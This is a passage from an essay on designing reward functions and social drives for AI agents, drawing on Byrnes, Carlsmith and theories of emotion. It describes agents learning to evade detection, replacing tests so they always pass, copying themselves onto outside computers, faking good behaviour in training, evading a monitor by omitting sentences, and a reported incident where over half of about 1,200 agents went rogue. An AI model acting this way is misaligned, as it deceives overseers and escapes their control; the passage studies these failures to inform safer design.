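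Hunger doesn't fully control people, either. They fast for religious reasons, diet and go on hunger strike. An even clearer example, from Byrnes's *Reward function design: a starter pack*, is that many people avoid a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though it would be rewarding. Some people who are already addicted take a medicine that makes alcohol unpleasant or blocks the effect of opioids. These people use what they have learned to override an inborn reward, and even to change it. We usually admire this in a person, but an agent's designer would have less reason to be pleased if the agent changed the reward that was meant to keep it safe.

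### Byrnes on the design of reward functions

The reward function is the part of an agent's program that computes its reward. Byrnes points out that it may be only a few lines long and still determine what the agent becomes. If a programmer swaps the +1 and −1 rewards in a program that learns the board game Reversi, the program becomes an expert at losing. Textbooks on reinforcement learning spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and hundreds of pages on how to maximise it. Byrnes also criticises neuroscientists who work with AI for studying how the brain learns from rewards while mostly ignoring the hypothalamus and brainstem, where he thinks the rewards originate. He wants reward function design to become its own field.

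His main worry is that a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught. Suppose an agent gains 5 by cheating and loses 20 if somebody notices. Its average result is

5 − 20 × (chance of getting caught)

If the agent has a 50% chance of being caught, cheating lowers its reward by 5 on average, and it learns to be honest. If it gets better at hiding and the chance falls to 10%, cheating raises its reward by 3 on average. The agent learns to avoid detection because it is penalized only when caught. Byrnes calls such rewards "behaviorist" because they depend on what an observer can see the agent do, and he thinks they will eventually produce agents that behave well only while someone is watching.

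He doesn't think human kindness works like this. Most people would feel bad about pressing a button for profit if it hurt aliens so far away that nobody would ever find out, and the thought alone is enough to produce the feeling. In Byrnes's terms, the reward function responds to what the brain represents as well as to what the senses detect, which is caring in Zador's sense.

Genes can build a circuit that reacts to the sight of a spider, but not one that directly detects a spider behind you. If only the sight were unpleasant, you could make it stop by shutting your eyes. Byrnes believes the brain avoids this problem with thought assessors, learned circuits whose predictions of inborn reactions can trigger a real negative reward when you merely believe a spider is near.

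Byrnes offers an explanation of why people don't gradually learn that absent friends can't reward or punish them. In his account, inborn detectors for faces, voices and touch signal to the brain when a person is present, and a circuit learns from those occasions what people are like. When nobody is there, the circuit keeps making predictions but stops learning, so people don't unlearn their concern for those who are out of sight. He admits that this account is oversimplified, and it depends on circuits that nobody has yet found.

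### Which social feelings to copy

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) is Byrnes's attempt to apply these ideas to an AI that learns like a brain. He assumes that somebody has already built one and that it is ruthless, and he asks what reward function might have made it decent. His starting point is four inborn rewards, which he explains with a single mechanism:

| | Someone you regard as a friend | Someone you regard as an enemy |
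|---|---|---|
| You think about how they feel | Sympathy: their pleasure is rewarding | Schadenfreude: their suffering is rewarding |
| You think about how they feel about you | Approval: their good opinion is rewarding | Provocation: their anger at you is rewarding |

Sympathy alone isn't enough, because an extremely capable agent that wanted only to make people feel good might put everyone on a permanent heroin drip. Byrnes hopes that the reward for approval would restrain such an agent. People who want approval get into the habit of imagining how they look to those they admire, and some come to take pride in being honest or in respecting other people's wishes. Someone who is proud of being honest cares about what they are doing now, not just how things turn out.

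To build this, programmers would need to know which of the agent's concepts stand for human feelings. They could let it watch many videos of people and then search inside it for those concepts. They would also have it talk with real people and, unlike the parents of a teenager, could choose whose approval counts.

Byrnes describes several ways the plan could fail. The agent might care about the wrong things, ignoring people or spending resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Its wish to make people happy might gradually weaken its respect for what they want. He replies that a very weak reward for sympathy would have no effect and a very strong one would override every other motive, so some strength in between should work. But nobody knows the right strength. The parcel robot's designer doesn't know the right value of w either, but can find it by watching a few deliveries.

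Good behaviour might also depend on a balance of power. Perhaps people are honest because they could always be found out, which a far more powerful agent would not have to worry about. After debating this with himself at length, Byrnes decided that some pride is independent of the risk of exposure, but that it doesn't arise automatically. He is firmer about fear. A ruthless agent that was afraid of getting caught would wait to act until it had a very good plan. An engineer who copied only fear would make an agent cautious without making it care about others.

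A reward for approval can also teach an agent to seem honest, which Byrnes thinks is easier to learn than honesty. He therefore prefers to encourage honesty indirectly, through an inborn dislike of confusion, which is close to curiosity. An agent with this dislike might come to admire clear thinking and then be proud of telling people the truth, much as someone who loves wine tends to admire others who know about it and then to take pride in knowing about it too. Byrnes bases the idea partly on his own temperament. He says that the plan looks convoluted, that he is unsure of the mechanism, and that all of this is far short of what a safe design would need.

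### When surroundings change

Inborn desires suit the conditions in which they evolved. A taste for sweetness was useful when sweet food was scarce and mostly ripe fruit. Where sweet food is easy to get, the same taste leads many people to overeat. LeCun's fixed cost would have this weakness too. A robot in a warehouse with a single charger would benefit from a strong aversion to a low battery. In a building with a charger on every floor, the same aversion may make it keep interrupting its deliveries to recharge.

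A designer can reduce the problem by making a reward shrink as the need is met, as in Keramati and Gutkin's model. Wang's design similarly lets pleasant inborn signals run out temporarily to prevent overeating. Neither remedy helps if the signal no longer measures the right thing. For example, a robot's heat sensor placed next to a new, very hot motor will keep signaling danger even when the robot is safe.

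An alternative is to let the reward function change with the surroundings. Something then has to decide how it changes, and a learner that can influence that decision can make its rewards easier to get. Byrnes also objects that choosing cleverly among possible reward functions won't help if every one of them leads to a dangerous agent. He accepts that designers will have to find the strength of each reward by trial and error. Inborn drives vary in strength from person to person, and people at either extreme tend to have serious problems. But tests never quite match the real world, so an agent that shows compassion in a test full of other AIs might turn out to be indifferent to humans.

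### When the signal and its purpose come apart

Even in familiar surroundings, an agent may earn a high reward by doing something its designer never wanted. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking. An agent rewarded for writing code that passes a set of tests can replace the tests with ones that always pass. If the reward is people's praise, a powerful enough agent could get it by threatening their families.

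An agent can also go wrong when every reward it received was correct, because it acts on learned predictions of reward, and those may fail in a new situation. People who refuse an addictive drug are also an example, since their learned values disagree with the inborn reward the drug would have produced. Experience usually corrects a bad prediction, but if the agent's plan is to copy itself onto outside computers or rewrite its reward function, the correction comes too late.

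An agent that keeps learning from its reward will find the errors in that reward, but if it stops learning, it will keep whatever mistaken values it has at that moment. Byrnes has suggested stopping only certain kinds of learning in certain situations, as he thinks the brain does with concern for absent friends, but he says he has no general solution.

### Leaving out anger and rivalry

A designer who copied all human emotions would also copy rage, spite and the desire to outdo others. Byrnes doesn't propose this, and his mechanism suggests an easy way to avoid it. If the agent's circuits always classify other people as friends, it is never rewarded for provoking enemies or making them suffer. He thinks the agent could still stand up to a bully, because it would sympathise with the victim and understand what would help.

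An agent that could never feel spite might be bad at recognising it, because in Byrnes's theory people understand what others feel partly by briefly having a faint version of the same feeling. Byrnes considers giving the agent a very small amount of spite, perhaps only during training, or finding some other way for it to recognise the feeling. Leaving out anger could also have a drawback, since in Wang's model anger keeps the agent from giving up too soon on something valuable. An engineer could get that benefit from a rule that slows unlearning when something interferes, and the rule need not be called anger.

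The harmful effects of a desire for approval are harder to remove. The same reward that makes people honest and helpful also makes them compete for status. Designers could choose whose approval the agent wants, but Byrnes thinks the agent would probably still develop something like an ordinary drive for status, and would lie and cheat to satisfy it. He would tentatively keep the reward anyway, because wanting real people's approval also has good effects, such as respect for democratic fairness, and he would try to balance it against other motives.

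### Whether safe motives have to resemble human ones

All of this assumes that human motives are a good place to start. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan doubted this in *The Technological Singularity* (2015), calling humanlike emotions a crude way to influence behaviour and seeing no logical need for an AI to have them, as long as its reward function was suitable. When a reader quoted this to Byrnes, he replied that the book seems to confuse an agent's reward function with its goals. A suitable reward doesn't guarantee a suitable goal, as the drug and Reversi examples show in different ways.

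The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) makes a more detailed case against the need for human motives in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He is answering Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current methods give AIs a tangle of strange drives that will lead to catastrophe once the AIs are powerful enough. Carlsmith agrees that strange drives would be disastrous in an AI that pursued its own long-term goals as hard as it could, but slightly flawed human motives might be disastrous there too. He thinks developers should instead aim for an AI that follows instructions safely.

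The most important motive for this purpose is a readiness to reject any option to go rogue, such as seizing power or escaping control. It applies to actions rather than distant outcomes, and it only has to work on the dangerous opportunities the AI actually meets. Carlsmith compares it to image recognition programs, many of which are reliable enough to use even though they make mistakes no person would make.

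He concedes that an AI with a long-term goal might find a harmful way to achieve it that its rules don't forbid, or might fake good behaviour during training. He also concedes that strange motives make it harder for people to predict what an AI will do in a new situation. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange drives to restrain AIs that are smarter than people, and would rather nobody had to try.

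In his essay, he drew some comfort from how well current AIs behave in unfamiliar situations. Eight months later, in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 agents had an opportunity to go rogue, and more than half of them took it. This shows that those agents' motives weren't reliable, but it doesn't refute his claim that a motive can be strange and still be reliable.

Carlsmith and Byrnes agree more than the title of the essay suggests. Both want an agent to refuse certain actions because of the actions themselves, not their consequences, and Byrnes also says it would be surprising if the best plan copied biology. But Carlsmith is writing about AIs that developers build with today's methods and that have already learned a great deal from human text, while Byrnes is thinking of an agent that learns mainly from its reward and would have no human habits to fall back on. An agent's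 behavior depends more on its reward function the less it learns by imitating people.

### What each theory of emotion advises

If Rolls is right that emotions are the states rewards and punishers produce, a designer should concentrate on the list of inborn rewards. Each reward needs a detector that is hard to trigger falsely, a limit beyond which more of it stops being rewarding, and a strength that lets other rewards sometimes outweigh it. Because these signals set the agent's goals, the designer should test each one by looking for undesirable ways to trigger it.

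In Broekens's theory, emotion expresses prediction error, so an agent needs no emotional reward on top of its ordinary one. This implies that designers should work on improving the agent's predictions, as does Sutskever's first suggestion, that emotions are something like a value function. Even without an emotional reward, it might be useful for the agent to display its predictions. Moerland and colleagues note that emotions can show people a robot's internal state, and a robot that signalled alarm before entering a risky area would give them time to step in.

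On Sloman's account, a designer could leave out the reward and build mechanisms that produce goals directly. A smoke detector could give a building's robot the goal of getting everyone outside. The robot would have no score to inflate, which removes one kind of cheating. But it would still need a correct idea of "everyone" and "outside", and it might choose a harmful way to get people out.

Simon's interrupt leads to the most practical advice for current systems. A designer can build a monitor that watches for signs of danger and halts the agent when it finds them, and can place it where the agent's training cannot affect it. When the agent wrote about unauthorised harm, such a monitor could have detected that sentence, stopped the agent and alerted a human, even if the agent did not care about the harm. The monitor would also have to keep working if agents learned to omit such sentences.

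According to Barrett's theory, people have no inborn emotions for an engineer to copy. If she is right, an agent will build anything resembling fear or kindness from a general sense of good and bad and the concepts it learns. Its designer should then worry less about a list of drives and more about what the agent reads and how people treat it and one another while it learns.
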